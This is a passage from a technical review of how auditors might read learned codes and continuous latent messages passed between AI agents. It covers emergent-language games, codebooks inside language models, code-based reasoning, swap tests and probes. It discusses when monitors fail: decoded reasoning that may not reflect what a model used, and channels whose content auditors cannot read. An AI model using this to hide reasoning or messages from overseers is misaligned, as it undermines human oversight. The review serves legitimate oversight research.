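Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, tried two scores for compositionality besides topographic similarity. Both scores are based on the idea that a language is compositional if each symbol stands for one element of the input, independently of the other symbols. Positional disentanglement measures how far each position in a message is reserved for one attribute. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement measures how far each symbol stands for one thing wherever it appears. Neither score correlated highly with topographic similarity, but all three behaved much alike in most of the experiments, which disappointed the researchers.

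They also found no correlation between how compositional the agents' languages were and how well the agents handled new combinations. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) supports this with languages the researchers wrote by hand. One way to make a language non-compositional is to rotate it. Suppose a sender has to convey the size of an overcharge and the number of days a payment is late. In a compositional language, the sender gives each its own number, while in a rotated one it could send their sum and difference. A network can easily recover both quantities from these, although neither number represents the overcharge or the delay by itself. In the experiments, non-compositional languages could be as quick to learn as compositional ones, or quicker, and could generalise as well or better.

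That paper suggests that researchers might stop treating compositionality as a goal, since the preference for it may only reflect a human bias. Auditors still have good reason to prefer compositional codes, but these results undermine the hope that agents would develop readable codes simply because such codes work better on new cases.

### Continuous, Gumbel-softmax and quantised messages compared

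In their 2022 paper, Carmeli and colleagues compared three kinds of channel in the same games. The first sent continuous vectors. The second used Gumbel-softmax, which picks one symbol at a time. The third rounded each number in a vector to one of a few evenly spaced levels, with no learned codebook.

Quantised (rounded) messages worked about as well as continuous ones in all four games, even when the receiver had to choose from the largest number of candidates. Gumbel-softmax did much worse in most cases. Rounding the messages throughout training gave about the same results as rounding them only afterwards. With vectors of 50 numbers, even two levels per number were enough for near-perfect results in the game with artificial objects, provided the agents had trained with rounding.

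However, the channels had very different capacities. A typical quantised message had 100 numbers with ten levels each, or about 332 bits, while only about 13 bits are needed to identify one of the 10,000 artificial objects. The single-symbol Gumbel-softmax channel had a vocabulary of 100 in that game, or 6.6 bits, so it could give distinct names to at most 100 of the objects. Capacity isn't the whole explanation, because a version that sent several symbols could send a million different messages and still did poorly with many candidates. Carmeli and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of using discrete messages to train recurrent networks, which produce symbols one after another.

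They also counted the distinct messages that each sender used for the test items:

| Game | Test items | Gumbel-softmax, one symbol | Gumbel-softmax, several symbols | Quantised vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the artificial object | 1,000 | 58 | 948 | 1,000 |
| Find the image | 1,024 | 16 | 391 | 1,016 |
| Find the sentence | 1,001 | 8 | 116 | 1,001 |
| Name the sentence's topic | 1,042 | 20 | 125 | 1,042 |

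The last row matters most for auditing. The sentences are questions from bank customers, and the receiver only has to identify which of 77 topics each belongs to, so 77 messages would be enough. The quantised sender produced a different message for every one of the 1,042 sentences, even those on the same topic. An auditor who tabulated whole messages would therefore find only one case of each, and would lose the main practical benefit of a discrete channel, which is that messages recur and can be counted.

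Neither the study nor the experiments by Chen and colleagues tested what any symbol meant. Chen and colleagues trained agents separately and compared codes from a learned codebook with continuous vectors. They gave each agent mostly one class of pictures and varied how much the agents' training data overlapped, from 5 to 90 per cent. They measured the error in the reconstructed picture. On a further set of retinal images, messages of 32 codes gave an average error 7.1 per cent lower than a plain autoencoder did, in line with their other results.

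The variational autoencoder's continuous messages still performed best when the agents' experience differed most, where Chen and colleagues had expected discrete codes to help. In one experiment, agents trained on half-continuous, half-discrete messages did better with codes once their experience overlapped by more than 90 per cent, but this advantage disappeared when agents used only one kind of message throughout. Picture error doesn't measure whether an outsider could have understood the codes better than the continuous messages.

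### The AI Mother Tongue experiments

*AI Mother Tongue* tries to interpret the codes its agents use. Two agents play a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each chooses to cooperate or defect. Both get a picture of a handwritten digit, and they exchange codes from a shared, pre-trained codebook. Software tracks how often they use each code and builds a dictionary that links codes to actions.

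The dictionary showed three phases over 10,000 rounds. In roughly the first 100 rounds, the agents tried some codes for defection. Between rounds 100 and 200, they used many different codes for cooperation. After that, they settled on one sequence and rarely used any other. The paper presents this as agents spontaneously developing an efficient language that researchers can read.

The dictionary is accurate because the developers wrote the link between codes and actions into the game, which limits what the dictionary can show. The agent cooperates if the first code number is in the lower half of the codebook and defects otherwise. The sender's code therefore determines its own move, so a table of codes against moves must show a perfect match whatever the agents learn.

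The agents could also learn to cooperate without communicating, because the digit changes the size of the reward but never the best joint choice. Mutual cooperation earns the pair 8 or 10 points in total, one-sided defection 3 or 4, and mutual defection nothing. Positive signalling ends once the sender uses the same sequence for every picture, because its messages then carry no information about the picture.

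The paper also suggests that the sequence (10, 15) could mean feigning defection before cooperating, and that (20, 33) could mean waiting before deciding to cooperate, but it tests neither reading. A test would require swapping one sequence for the other in a situation where the two strategies lead to different behaviour. Agents with the codebook reached a stable reward in about 200 rounds, while agents with neither the codebook nor an added incentive to communicate took about 9,000. Since the reward comes from cooperating, this comparison shows how fast the agents learned to cooperate, but not whether they communicated.

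*Beyond Reward Suppression* (Liu, 2026) reports that a fixed statistical monitor on a quantised channel did not reliably keep the symbols predictive of the agents' behaviour. The result comes from a similar small game, run with five random seeds.

### Training codes to match concepts

In *CtD*, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026) separate task success from interpretation most clearly. They again compared Gumbel-softmax with rounded vectors, and added a learned codebook. Besides accuracy, they report concept best matching, which pairs codes with concepts as favourably as possible and measures how often the pairing holds. A score of 1 means an auditor could replace every code with a word without error.

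Their method has two stages. First the sender gets several objects that share one concept, such as a blue circle and a blue square, and has to communicate what they have in common. Then it has to describe objects with several attributes by combining codes from the same codebook. The test phrases are combinations that never appeared in that stage's training data. These are the average results over five runs for agents with a learned codebook, with and without the first stage:

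| Objects | Accuracy without it | Concept match without it | Accuracy with it | Concept match with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial attribute lists | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Coloured shapes | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| QR codes | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.17 |

The test on coloured shapes covered 1,000 four-concept phrases, and each of the 17 concepts matched exactly one code. No experiment described so far comes closer to the short, exact dictionary an auditor would want. Agents with a learned codebook also had higher accuracy and concept match than agents with rounded vectors or Gumbel-softmax on all four sets of non-QR objects.

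This result depended on showing the sender several objects at once. The codebook alone did not produce it, since the agents in both halves of the table had one. In the first stage, when the researchers showed the sender one object instead of two, accuracy fell only slightly, but the match between codes and concepts dropped almost to chance. A sender that sees only a blue circle can succeed by transmitting anything that distinguishes that picture, but one that sees a blue circle and a blue square has to transmit what they share, the color blue.

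The QR codes show that agents can succeed with codes that are hard to interpret. QR codes contain the same kind of information as the artificial attribute lists, but they don't split visibly into parts. The agents were right 98 per cent of the time with codes that matched the concepts only 17 per cent of the time. Immediately after the first stage, before any practice at combining codes, accuracy was 0.48 and concept match was 0.52. Further training raised accuracy to 0.95 but cut the match to 0.17, so an operator who watched only the success rate would have seen an improvement and missed the drop in concept match.

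Statistical scores could mislead an auditor here too. For the QR codes without the first stage, mutual information between whole messages and whole phrases, adjusted for chance, was 0.94 out of 1, so messages closely matched phrases even though the codes in them didn't correspond to concepts. An auditor could look up a message that had occurred before but couldn't work out a new one. In the attribute lists, every code had a fixed meaning, but positional disentanglement was only 0.05 because the sender could put its codes in any order.

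The method depends on people knowing the concepts in advance. Carmeli and colleagues used data grouped by concept, and matched the codebook size to the number of concepts and the length of each message to the length of the phrase. The accounts department could probably assemble groups of invoices that share an overcharge or a new supplier. Assembling such groups would be harder for a planning model that may need to communicate a concept nobody has listed. Carmeli and colleagues' results were also less conclusive on photographs of everyday scenes.

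### From small agents to language models

A small game can disprove a general claim. Kottur and colleagues' 64-symbol agents and the QR-code agents are counterexamples to the claim that symbols from a finite list will be interpretable because they are finite, and results from larger models would not change that. Small games are also useful for testing auditing tools, because a method for building dictionaries that fails when the researcher knows every attribute of every object is unlikely to work on real invoices.

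These experiments can't show how often language models would develop unreadable codes. Most of the agents learned everything from their game, while a language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, so its codes might inherit distinctions that people make, which would help an auditor. But a language model also has far more to communicate than the colour of a triangle, and the auditor has no complete list of attributes to check its codes against. The closest thing to a language model in these experiments was DistilBERT, a small pre-trained network that encoded the bank customers' questions, but Carmeli and colleagues did not test what the symbols in those games meant.

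Some of the conditions that made codes readable would also be hard to reproduce. Kottur and colleagues had to remove the answering agent's memory, but developers value language models partly because they can use a long conversation. An operator could clear the context between invoices, but not between steps of a task that depend on earlier steps.

Referential games also make the message necessary, because the receiver has no other way to identify the target. A language model can often do much of its task without the message it receives, as Interlat's household tests showed. Researchers who move from small agents to large models therefore have to test whether the receiver uses the message before they study what the codes mean.

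## Experiments with learned codes in large models

Language models learn from human writing before anyone adds a codebook, so their codes might more often match concepts that people can name than the codes of small agents do. Labelling a code "football" implies that the code appears when the text is about football, and that forcing the model to use it makes the model write about football. Counting how often the code appears in text about football and in other text can support the first claim, but the second needs an experiment that changes the code.

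Nearly all the experiments with large models use codes inside a single model, with no sender or receiver, so they are only indirect evidence about messages between models.

### Codebooks inside a language model

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) put codebooks inside pretrained language models. Each layer of these models has several attention heads, which collect information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block, which processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running vector for the token. The researchers placed a codebook just before that addition, on every attention head, every feedforward block, or both, and left the running vector itself continuous.

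Each codebook typically had 10,000 entries. The software picks the k entries closest in direction to the model's vector and passes on their sum. With k = 8, one codebook can convey at most 91 bits per token. The larger of the two language models has 24 layers with 16 heads each, and one codebook per head gives it 384 codebooks and a limit of about 35,000 bits per token. An auditor who logged everything would get 3,072 code numbers for each token. Although each code number comes from a finite set, together they can carry more than twice the 16,384 bits needed to store one of the model's hidden states.

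Tamkin and colleagues then trained the whole model further with the codebooks in place, which means that they were interpreting a new model and not the original. This is how well several versions predicted the next token in Wikipedia articles:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codebooks | 50.5% |
| Codebooks on attention heads, k = 64 | 48.4% |
| Codebooks on attention heads, k = 8 | 46.7% |
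| 160 million parameters, no codebooks | 46.8% |
| Codebooks on feedforward blocks, k = 100 | 42.5% |

The researchers studied the k = 8 version most closely. Its codebooks reduced accuracy about as much as switching to a model less than half the size. Codebooks also roughly halved the larger model's speed, even with a fast search method. Accuracy fell less in a one-layer model trained on children's stories, from 59.3 to 57.9 per cent.

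The researchers labeled a code by collecting passages in which it was active and looking for what the passages had in common. They found codes for months that follow a preposition, names beginning with B, units of area and negative emotions. Some codes were active on a word next to the relevant one. A code for fighting, for example, might be active on "the" but not on "quarrel" in "the quarrel", so an auditor who matched codes to single words could miss the connection.

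The researchers checked a set of labels by writing a text pattern for each, such as one that matches years beginning with 2. The codes picked out these patterns with over 30 per cent higher average precision than the best single neurons. But the researchers had chosen codes that already looked easy to interpret, and they acknowledge that this may favour the codes slightly. The result supports those labels but doesn't show what share of all codes have a clear meaning.

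### Changing the codes

To test learned codes against known answers, Tamkin and colleagues built an artificial task with 100 numbered states, each of which can lead to ten others. A small model received sequences of states, one digit at a time, and had to predict what came next. Some of its codes identified the current state with 97.1 per cent precision on average, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best individual neurons. Individual neurons are a weak baseline for continuous vectors, since a probe could have combined all 128 neurons in the layer.

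The researchers then replaced the codes for the current state with the codes for another. When they did this in several feedforward layers at once, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to those for the new state, as the labels implied. Changing the codes in only one layer had a much smaller effect, because the model stored the same information in more than one place. An auditor who swapped a single code and saw little change could wrongly conclude that the model wasn't using the information.

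These clear results come from a model that did its task poorly. With one code active in each codebook, only 63.7 per cent of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 96.8 per cent without codebooks. A version with 128 active codes per codebook reached 95.8 per cent, but an auditor would have far more active codes to interpret.

Codes in the later layers also tended to cover several states. States that shared a code usually led to similar predictions, so these codes seem to group cases by what the model will do next. A label based only on what the model has just processed would leave this out. In the accounts department, one code might cover both overcharges and missing purchase orders because both lead to a hold.

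In the language models, the researchers looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens of a passage, and kept those that went with a recognisable topic. They then forced the model to use a topic's codes at every token. These are the shares of texts from the Wikipedia model that mentioned each topic:

| Topic | Normal | One active code replaced per codebook | All active codes replaced |
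|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

The replacements applied only to codebooks that contained a code for the topic. The scoring was crude, since any text with the word "game" counted as being about video games, and any text with "media" counted as being about films. Every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests about 40 texts per condition. Still, the increases are too large for a loose word list to explain easily, and they are in the direction expected from the labels.

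This experiment forced between 4 and 18 topic codes at every token, so it shows what the codes can do together. An auditor would want to know how a code affects the model in ordinary use. The experiment doesn't show, for example, that the model mentioned football in a particular ordinary text because one of those codes was active.

In the same year, two other groups, Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues, published work on sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's vector as a few active features from a large learned set. A sparse autoencoder can leave the original model unchanged, so the model loses no accuracy. Tamkin and colleagues argue that codes have a different advantage, which is that an inactive code contributes exactly zero. Features vary in strength, and a model might carry important information in weakly active ones that an auditor ignores.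 By 2026, researchers were also training models of up to 8 billion parameters to reason in codes instead of words.

### Reasoning in codes

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* introduces a method called Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR). Language models solve more mathematics problems when they write out the steps first, but this takes time. DLR replaces the written steps with a few codes that the model generates between the question and the answer.

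The developers build the codebook from about one million written solutions:

1. Software renders each solution as an image of the text, at most 1,024 pixels wide and high.
2. The encoder from DeepSeek-OCR2, a text-recognition system, turns the image into at most 256 vectors.
3. A quantiser replaces each vector with the nearest of 10,000 codebook entries.
4. The same system's decoder, which is itself a language model, learns to reproduce the solution from the codes.

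Using an image as an intermediate step helps because the encoder has already learned to pack text into few vectors. With a general-purpose image encoder, average accuracy fell by 3.0 points and the model needed 31.4 codes per question instead of 5.2.

The language model then learns the codes in three stages. First, the developers freeze the model and train only the small networks that connect it to the codebook, so that it can produce a solution's text after reading the solution's codes. Next, they train the model to take a question and produce the codes of a reference solution, then the answer. This stage also changes the codebook vectors, so an auditor needs the version saved afterwards. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the codebook and decoder stay fixed while the model generates its own codes. The developers reward correct answers, the right format and codes whose decoded text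 leads another language model to the correct answer.

The tests with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, used four sets of school mathematics questions:

| Reasoning before the answer | Average length | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27.4% | 9.2% | 69.4% | 86.3% |
| Codes, before reinforcement learning | 5.3 codes | 47.4% | 13.7% | 70.3% | 96.1% |
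| Codes, after reinforcement learning | 5.4 codes | 62.2% | 19.3% | 72.3% | 97.8% |
| Written steps | 105.1 tokens | 83.1% | 52.3% | 82.9% | 98.5% |

The code sequences were about 19 times shorter than the written steps and could carry at most 72 bits on average, compared with roughly 1,800 for the text. But average accuracy was 16 points lower with the codes, and the gap was widest on GSM-Hard, which uses GSM8K's questions with much larger numbers. The written-steps model wasn't trained with reinforcement learning either, so the comparison somewhat favors the codes.

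On competition problems from MATH-500, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 54.0 per cent with about 30 codes and 69.4 per cent with about 311 tokens of written steps. A 2-billion-parameter model scored higher with codes (34.0 per cent) than with written steps (29.2 per cent).

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* argues that discrete codes also work better than continuous reasoning vectors. Its closest rival, Render-of-Thought, also learns from images of written steps but uses continuous vectors. With a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, Render-of-Thought averaged 55.4 per cent. DLR averaged 57.3 per cent before reinforcement learning and 63.2 per cent after it, so most of its lead came from reinforcement learning. The comparison covers accuracy and length, but not whether an outsider can learn more from the codes than from the vectors.

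### What the decoded text shows

The evidence that DLR's codes are interpretable is six worked examples in which the decoder turns the model's codes back into text. In one, two people share nine pizzas of ten slices each. The decoded text shows 10 multiplied by 9 to get 90, then divided by 2 to get the correct answer, 45.

The decoder gets the codes but not the question, so it probably couldn't have produced those numbers unless the codes contained them, which is good evidence that the codes hold information about the calculation. But the text concludes that there were 45 people at a party, and in another example the name Tom changes to Sarah halfway through. The decoder evidently fills gaps with plausible details. Liu, in the paper on the video model, warns more generally that a language model attached to another model's representations can produce a fluent description from its own training,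 even when the representations contain little.

It is harder to tell whether the model used the decoded steps to reach its answer. On SVAMP, the set that includes the pizza question, the model scored 69.4 per cent with no reasoning and 70.3 per cent with codes before reinforcement learning. The model may not need the codes for many of these questions, even if their decoded text looks sensible.

A question about a lemon tree shows the problem. The tree costs $90 to plant and $3 a year to maintain, grows 2,256,855 lemons a year, and each lemon sells for $1.50. The model correctly answers that the tree will start earning money after one year. The decoded text never mentions the number of lemons. It multiplies 90 by $1.50 to get $135 and then multiplies that by 12, which has nothing to do with the question. The paper attributes this to noise in the reconstruction. That may be right, but the model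 may also have answered 1 because the harvest was enormous, and the decoded text doesn't show which happened.

The training gives further reason for caution, because the model learns to generate the codes of a reference solution whether or not it needs them for the answer. The reward for useful decoded text doesn't test what the model relied on, since the other model that checks the text also gets the question and could solve it without the text. Removing this reward lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 3.7 points but hardly changed the results on SVAMP and MultiArith.

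The reasoning can also reach the answer without passing through the codes. The model computes hidden states at every code position, and its attention layers can use those states directly when it writes the answer. The positions could also help by giving the model extra room for computation, whatever codes occupy them. This complicates one of the paper's better pieces of evidence, which is that average accuracy fell by 12.4 points when the developers forced the model to stop after four codes. Stopping early removes both the later codes and the room they provide, so the drop could come from losing either.

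Swapping codes would be a more direct test. Another of the paper's examples asks how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The decoded text gives 180 and then 540. An auditor could change the distance to 70 metres, save the codes the model generates, and insert them after the original question. An answer of 630 would show that the codes determined the answer, while 540 would show that the model worked from the question. Inserting random codes of the same length would show how much the extra positions help by themselves.

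The auditor should also replace codes with others that decode to the same text. If the answer changes, the codes contain information that affects the answer but is missing from the decoded text. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* calls the codes a reliable causal carrier of the computation but reports no experiment that swaps them.

If the model sent its codes to a second model, the receiver would not get the sender's hidden states, so it could not use them in place of the codes. But a receiver that also had the question could still ignore the codes.

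### Eight codes for a video model

Liu looked for nameable concepts in V-JEPA 2, a video model that wasn't trained to use codes. The model learns by predicting hidden parts of a clip. It predicts internal vectors instead of pixels, so it produces no picture that a person could check. Liu kept the model fixed and trained a quantiser with eight codes on its vectors from 48 clips. Each clip gives 1,568 vectors, one for each small patch of the picture over two frames.

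The codes are computed from V-JEPA 2's internal state, but the model never takes them as input. Changing a code therefore can't change the model's behavior, and the experiment can test only whether codes correlate with concepts.

Liu compared pairs of actions that differ in some physical respect and recorded the most common code in each clip:

| Contrast | First action | Second action | Published p-value | p-value with each clip counted once |
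|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grip | Archery: all code 5 | Bowling: 90% code 5, 10% code 4 | 0.00012 | 0.31 |
| Object shape | Kite flying: 90% code 5, 10% code 4 | High jump: all code 5 | 0.00012 | 0.31 |
| Timing | Archery: all code 5 | Marching: 70% code 5, 20% code 4, 10% code 3 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.17 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the codes and actions were unrelated. The published p-values are very small, but they come from at most ten clips per action, so a figure of 10 per cent represents one clip. Archery and bowling differ only by one bowling clip with code 4.

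The last column applies the same chi-squared test to ten clips per action, and none of the differences is significant. Counting each clip 16 times, which is also the number of frames sampled from it, and applying a standard correction gives the published 0.00012. Liu acknowledges that the tests treat parts of the same clip as independent and that the real sample size is closer to the number of clips, but still maintains that the differences are genuine. An auditor could easily make the same mistake by treating eight codes from one message about one invoice as eight independent cases.

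The effects are also small. The mutual information between code and action is about 0.05 bits for the first two contrasts and 0.17 for the third, out of a possible 1 bit. (Liu's paper labels its figures of 0.036 and 0.117 as bits, but they match these values if they are in nats, or natural-log units.) Chance alone would produce about 0.04 bits in the first two contrasts and 0.07 in the third, according to the small-sample correction described earlier.

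As a baseline, Liu ran random noise through the system and found no mutual information. This shows that the quantiser doesn't create spurious differences between batches of noise, but not how often two random groups of real clips would differ by one clip. Shuffling the action labels would test that, and Liu recommends it for future work.

Design choices also affected the results. An earlier version averaged the vectors within each frame and showed no significant difference for grip (p = 0.357). Only one of three training settings for the final design avoided codebook collapse.

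Even a strong association wouldn't show what the codes mean, because archery and bowling differ not only in grip but also in background, equipment and whether they take place outdoors. Code 5 is the most common code for all five actions, yet the dictionary that Liu's software compiled links it to archery. Anyone using that entry to identify new clips would mistake most clips of bowling, marching, kite flying and high jumping for archery. Liu interprets the shared code as a sign that V-JEPA 2 represents what the actions have in common, such as gravity and the way bodies move. Eight codes may also be too few to separate the actions, and Liu plans to test this with 32 or 64.

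### Codes as messages between language models

Xie and Alanwar propose judging any new codebook for AI agents by whether a person can audit it. Searches up to October 2026 found no system in which language models send one another vector-quantised codes, and no audit of such a system, though such work may exist.

The designs that come closest still transmit continuous vectors. In Peng and colleagues' StateBridge, the sender writes a message, and the system transmits the hidden states of the message's last 64 or so tokens. The software uses the tokens to adjust these vectors but doesn't pass the tokens on. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* studies language models that start from a masked text and fill it in over several passes. Each agent sends four vectors of 128 numbers and no token IDs. The receiver gets an average of the other agents' vectors, so an auditor needs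 to log each message before the averaging to know which agent sent it.

Learned codes do carry messages between simpler agents. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* describes agents that encode their observations with a 16-entry codebook, so each message takes 4 bits. The paper describes the codes as having semantic structure and reports an average entropy of 3.1 bits, about the same as if the agents used nine codes equally often. This entropy shows that the agents vary their codes, but it doesn't show what the codes mean. The agents also decide when to send a message, so silence acts as a seventeenth symbol that a log of codes alone would omit.

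No study found for this report compares how well auditors do on matched discrete and continuous channels. Liu's survey divides communication between language models into natural language and latent messages, with no separate category for learned codes. Zhang and Emu apply the same swap test to blended embeddings, hidden states and caches, and the test could also be applied to codes. Within a single model, the closest work is Tamkin and colleagues' comparison of codes with neurons, but it covers selected concepts and tests only one neuron at a time on the continuous side.

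The diffusion agents' channel would suit the missing experiment because it already has a narrow point where a quantiser would fit. Its four vectors take up 8,192 bits at 16 bits per number. Replacing each vector with one of 1,024 codes would limit a message to 40 bits. A third version could use a noisy continuous channel of the kind described earlier, with the same 40-bit limit on average. This would require noise with nearly nine times the variance of the signal. The researchers would train all three versions on the same task, then give separate teams of auditors the same access and number of hours to find out what the messages contain. Comparing the codes with the noisy vectors would show whether any advantage of the codes came from the low rate alone.

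## Experiments that audit continuous messages directly

Researchers have tested continuous messages between language models far more directly than learned codes. With white-box access, an auditor can save the vectors, use a probe to search them for a specific fact, replace one message with another before it reaches the receiver, and have another model describe the vectors in English. These methods make it possible to audit a continuous channel, but it is less clear how much an auditor can conclude from each one, because any of them can mislead when used alone.

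### Replacing the message

Zhang and Emu audited LatentMAS, in which each agent hands its key-value cache to the next. They used the swap test described earlier, with the last agent as the receiver, and compared four conditions:

- no message
- the current message, which the other agents produced from the problem at hand
- a message of similar length that the same agents produced from another problem
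- a message that the receiver produced for itself from the current problem, using the same amount of computation

The total effect of the channel is the receiver's accuracy with the current message minus its accuracy with no message. Zhang and Emu split this into two parts, which can be called the presence effect and the content effect:

total effect = presence effect + content effect

The presence effect is the accuracy with another problem's message minus the accuracy with no message. It includes any effect a message has regardless of which problem it came from, such as giving the receiver more context to process. The content effect is the accuracy with the current problem's message minus the accuracy with another problem's message.

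On the school mathematics questions in GSM8K, the total effect for Qwen3-4B was −1.00 percentage point. Suppose the receiver solves 90 per cent of the problems with no message. Another problem's message would lower this to 83.83 per cent, and the current message would bring it back up to 89.00:

−6.17 + 5.17 = −1.00

The receiver did use content from the current problem, but the benefit was slightly smaller than the harm of receiving a message at all. The 95 per cent intervals for both effects exclude zero. Because the two effects nearly cancel, someone who compared only the 90 and the 89 would wrongly conclude that the messages hardly mattered.

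The other results, in percentage points, show how much the split varies:

| Model and test | Problems | Runs of each | Presence effect | Content effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | 3 | −6.17 | +5.17 | −1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 60 | 2 | +3.96 | −2.29 | +1.67 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 60 | 1 | +8.33 | +6.67 | +15.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 40 | 1 | +8.13 | +1.88 | +10.00 |
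| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 80 | 2 | −2.97 | +2.34 | −0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 40 | 2 | −1.56 | +1.56 | 0.00 |

On GSM8K, both parts change sign with the larger model, although chance could explain a reversal on 60 problems. On the competition problems in MATH-500, a message about a different problem would have produced more than half of Qwen3-4B's 15-point gain. The interval for the content effect runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points, so the effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to most of the gain. For Qwen3-8B, that interval includes zero, and the 10-point gain amounts to four problems out of 40. The intervals for the science questions in ARC-Challenge also include zero.

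Useful content doesn't have to come from another agent. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B did 2.00 points worse with the other agents' message than with its own, though the interval for this difference includes zero. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B did 10.00 points better with the other agents' message than with its own, with an interval of 2.50 to 20.00, or one to eight problems. It also did 10.00 points better with the other agents' message than with no message, so its own message added nothing, whereas a message about a different problem added eight points. This pattern is odd and, with 40 problems, may well be due to chance.

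Zhang and Emu also measured how much each replacement changed the receiver's probabilities for the first token of its answer. Large changes did not reliably correspond to higher or lower accuracy. An auditor who checks only whether a message changes the receiver's predictions may flag messages that don't affect its decision.

Almost all of this would work unchanged on discrete codes. The auditor could use the same four conditions and calculate the same effects, because these depend only on the receiver's output. Zhang and Emu also describe restoring parts of the current message inside another problem's message to find out which parts matter, and an auditor could do that one symbol at a time. Two steps would change. Zhang and Emu need a probe to find out what a message reveals about the sender, but with short code messages the auditor can count. The auditor would also use random codes instead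 of random noise for the extra check.

### When the receiver needs the message

The receiver in these tests has the question, so it can often find the answer by itself. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, compared such tasks with ones where the receiver can't succeed without the message. In the second kind, the sender gets four made-up facts, each pairing two nonsense words. The receiver gets one of the words and must say which of four others goes with it. It never sees the facts, so without the message it would have to guess and would be right about 25 per cent of the time.

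They ran 500 cases three times for each of three systems, with Qwen3-8B as the receiver:

| System | Accuracy with the current message | Accuracy with another case's message |
|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, full cache | 100.0% | 11.1% |
| KVComm, 11 of the cache's 36 layers | 31.6% | 22.6% |
| Cache-to-Cache, translated cache | 23.0% | 22.7% |

With LatentMAS, the receiver did worse than guessing when it got the wrong message, because it followed that message and gave the other case's answer about 64 per cent of the time. The 100 per cent accuracy held when the researchers put the facts into short paragraphs, and other models scored between 84 and 100 per cent with the current message.

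The test found no sign that Cache-to-Cache conveyed the private facts, but Cheng and colleagues don't conclude that its published gains are false. Its developers designed it for two models that process the same text, so the test goes beyond the method's intended use. The accounts department, however, would need it to convey private facts, which is what the test measures.

Cheng and colleagues found that the content of LatentMAS messages had almost no effect on scores on ordinary benchmarks. Over five runs of 500 GSM8K problems, Qwen3-8B scored 93.68 per cent whether it received the current problem's message or another problem's (the 90 per cent interval for the difference was −0.98 to +0.98 points). Qwen3-4B scored 1.52 points higher with the current problem's message, compared with Zhang and Emu's estimate of 5.17. The larger samples make the reversal on GSM8K look more like noise. However,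 Cheng and colleagues took their GSM8K problems from the benchmark's training set. If the models had memorised some of them, they would have needed the messages less.

All seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark had a content effect within 2.8 points of zero. Cheng and colleagues chose that limit in advance to match the average gain over text that Zou and colleagues reported for teams working in sequence. The results make it unlikely that the caches' content explains a gain of that size on these tasks, but they don't show whether the caches are better or worse than text.

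The choice of control can hide this. On MedQA, the set of medical exam questions, replacing Qwen3-8B's message with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, while replacing it with another question's message lowered it by 0.4. An auditor who used only zeros would have concluded that the receiver relied heavily on the message's content. A cache of zeros is unlike anything the model has processed before, so it can disrupt the receiver in a way that an ordinary cache doesn't.

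*On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS*, an abstract from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, also casts doubt on the value of the transfer. Removing the transfer left accuracy on mathematics and science questions about the same or better. On coding tasks, the latent team beat a single agent, but a team that communicated in text did much better than either.

### Changing one fact

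*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* reports a more specific test, using the diffusion agents described earlier, which send each other four short vectors. The researchers changed a single fact in what the sender had processed, generated a new message and gave it to the same receiver. In the smaller model, Tiny-A2D, 89.4 per cent of the answers changed and 72.9 per cent became the answer that the new fact implied. In the larger one, Dream-7B, every answer followed the new fact. The paper concludes that researchers can test whether vectors carry information that affects a decision without translating them into sentences.

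In the accounts department, the auditor could change the invoice's 120 units to 100, have the sender process it again and give the receiver the new message. If the receiver now pays the invoice instead of holding it, the message conveys the mismatch in some form. But the auditor has to guess which fact to change, and the test can't show whether the message conveys facts the auditor didn't change.

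These agents also answered 1,000 science questions from the QASC benchmark, with one of the two relevant facts given to each agent. Accuracy was 72.6 per cent with no message, 80.8 with the current one and 46.8 with another question's. Zhang and Emu's formula gives:

−25.8 + 34.0 = +8.2

The content effect was 34.0 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 30.7 to 37.2, but the message improved accuracy by only 8.2 points over sending no message. The other 25.8 points are harm from the wrong message. This harm probably arose because the researchers trained the channel to preserve the label of the correct answer and picked replacement messages from questions with a different label, so the wrong message would have pointed the receiver to a wrong option. An auditor therefore also needs the no-message result to measure how much communicating helps.

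The 80.8 per cent came from four rounds of messages. A single exchange just before the answer reached 87.8 per cent and would leave an auditor with fewer messages to examine. But on a task where one agent had to request a code from the other and wait for the reply, a single late exchange succeeded only 10.8 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for repeated exchanges.

### What probes and sparse autoencoders recover

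Replacement tests show whether the receiver uses a message, but they reveal little about what else the message contains. Auditors use probes and sparse autoencoders to study those contents. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, another ICML 2026 abstract, analysed a four-agent system on mathematics, science and coding tasks. Probes on the hidden states identified the task and the agent that produced each state with almost perfect accuracy.

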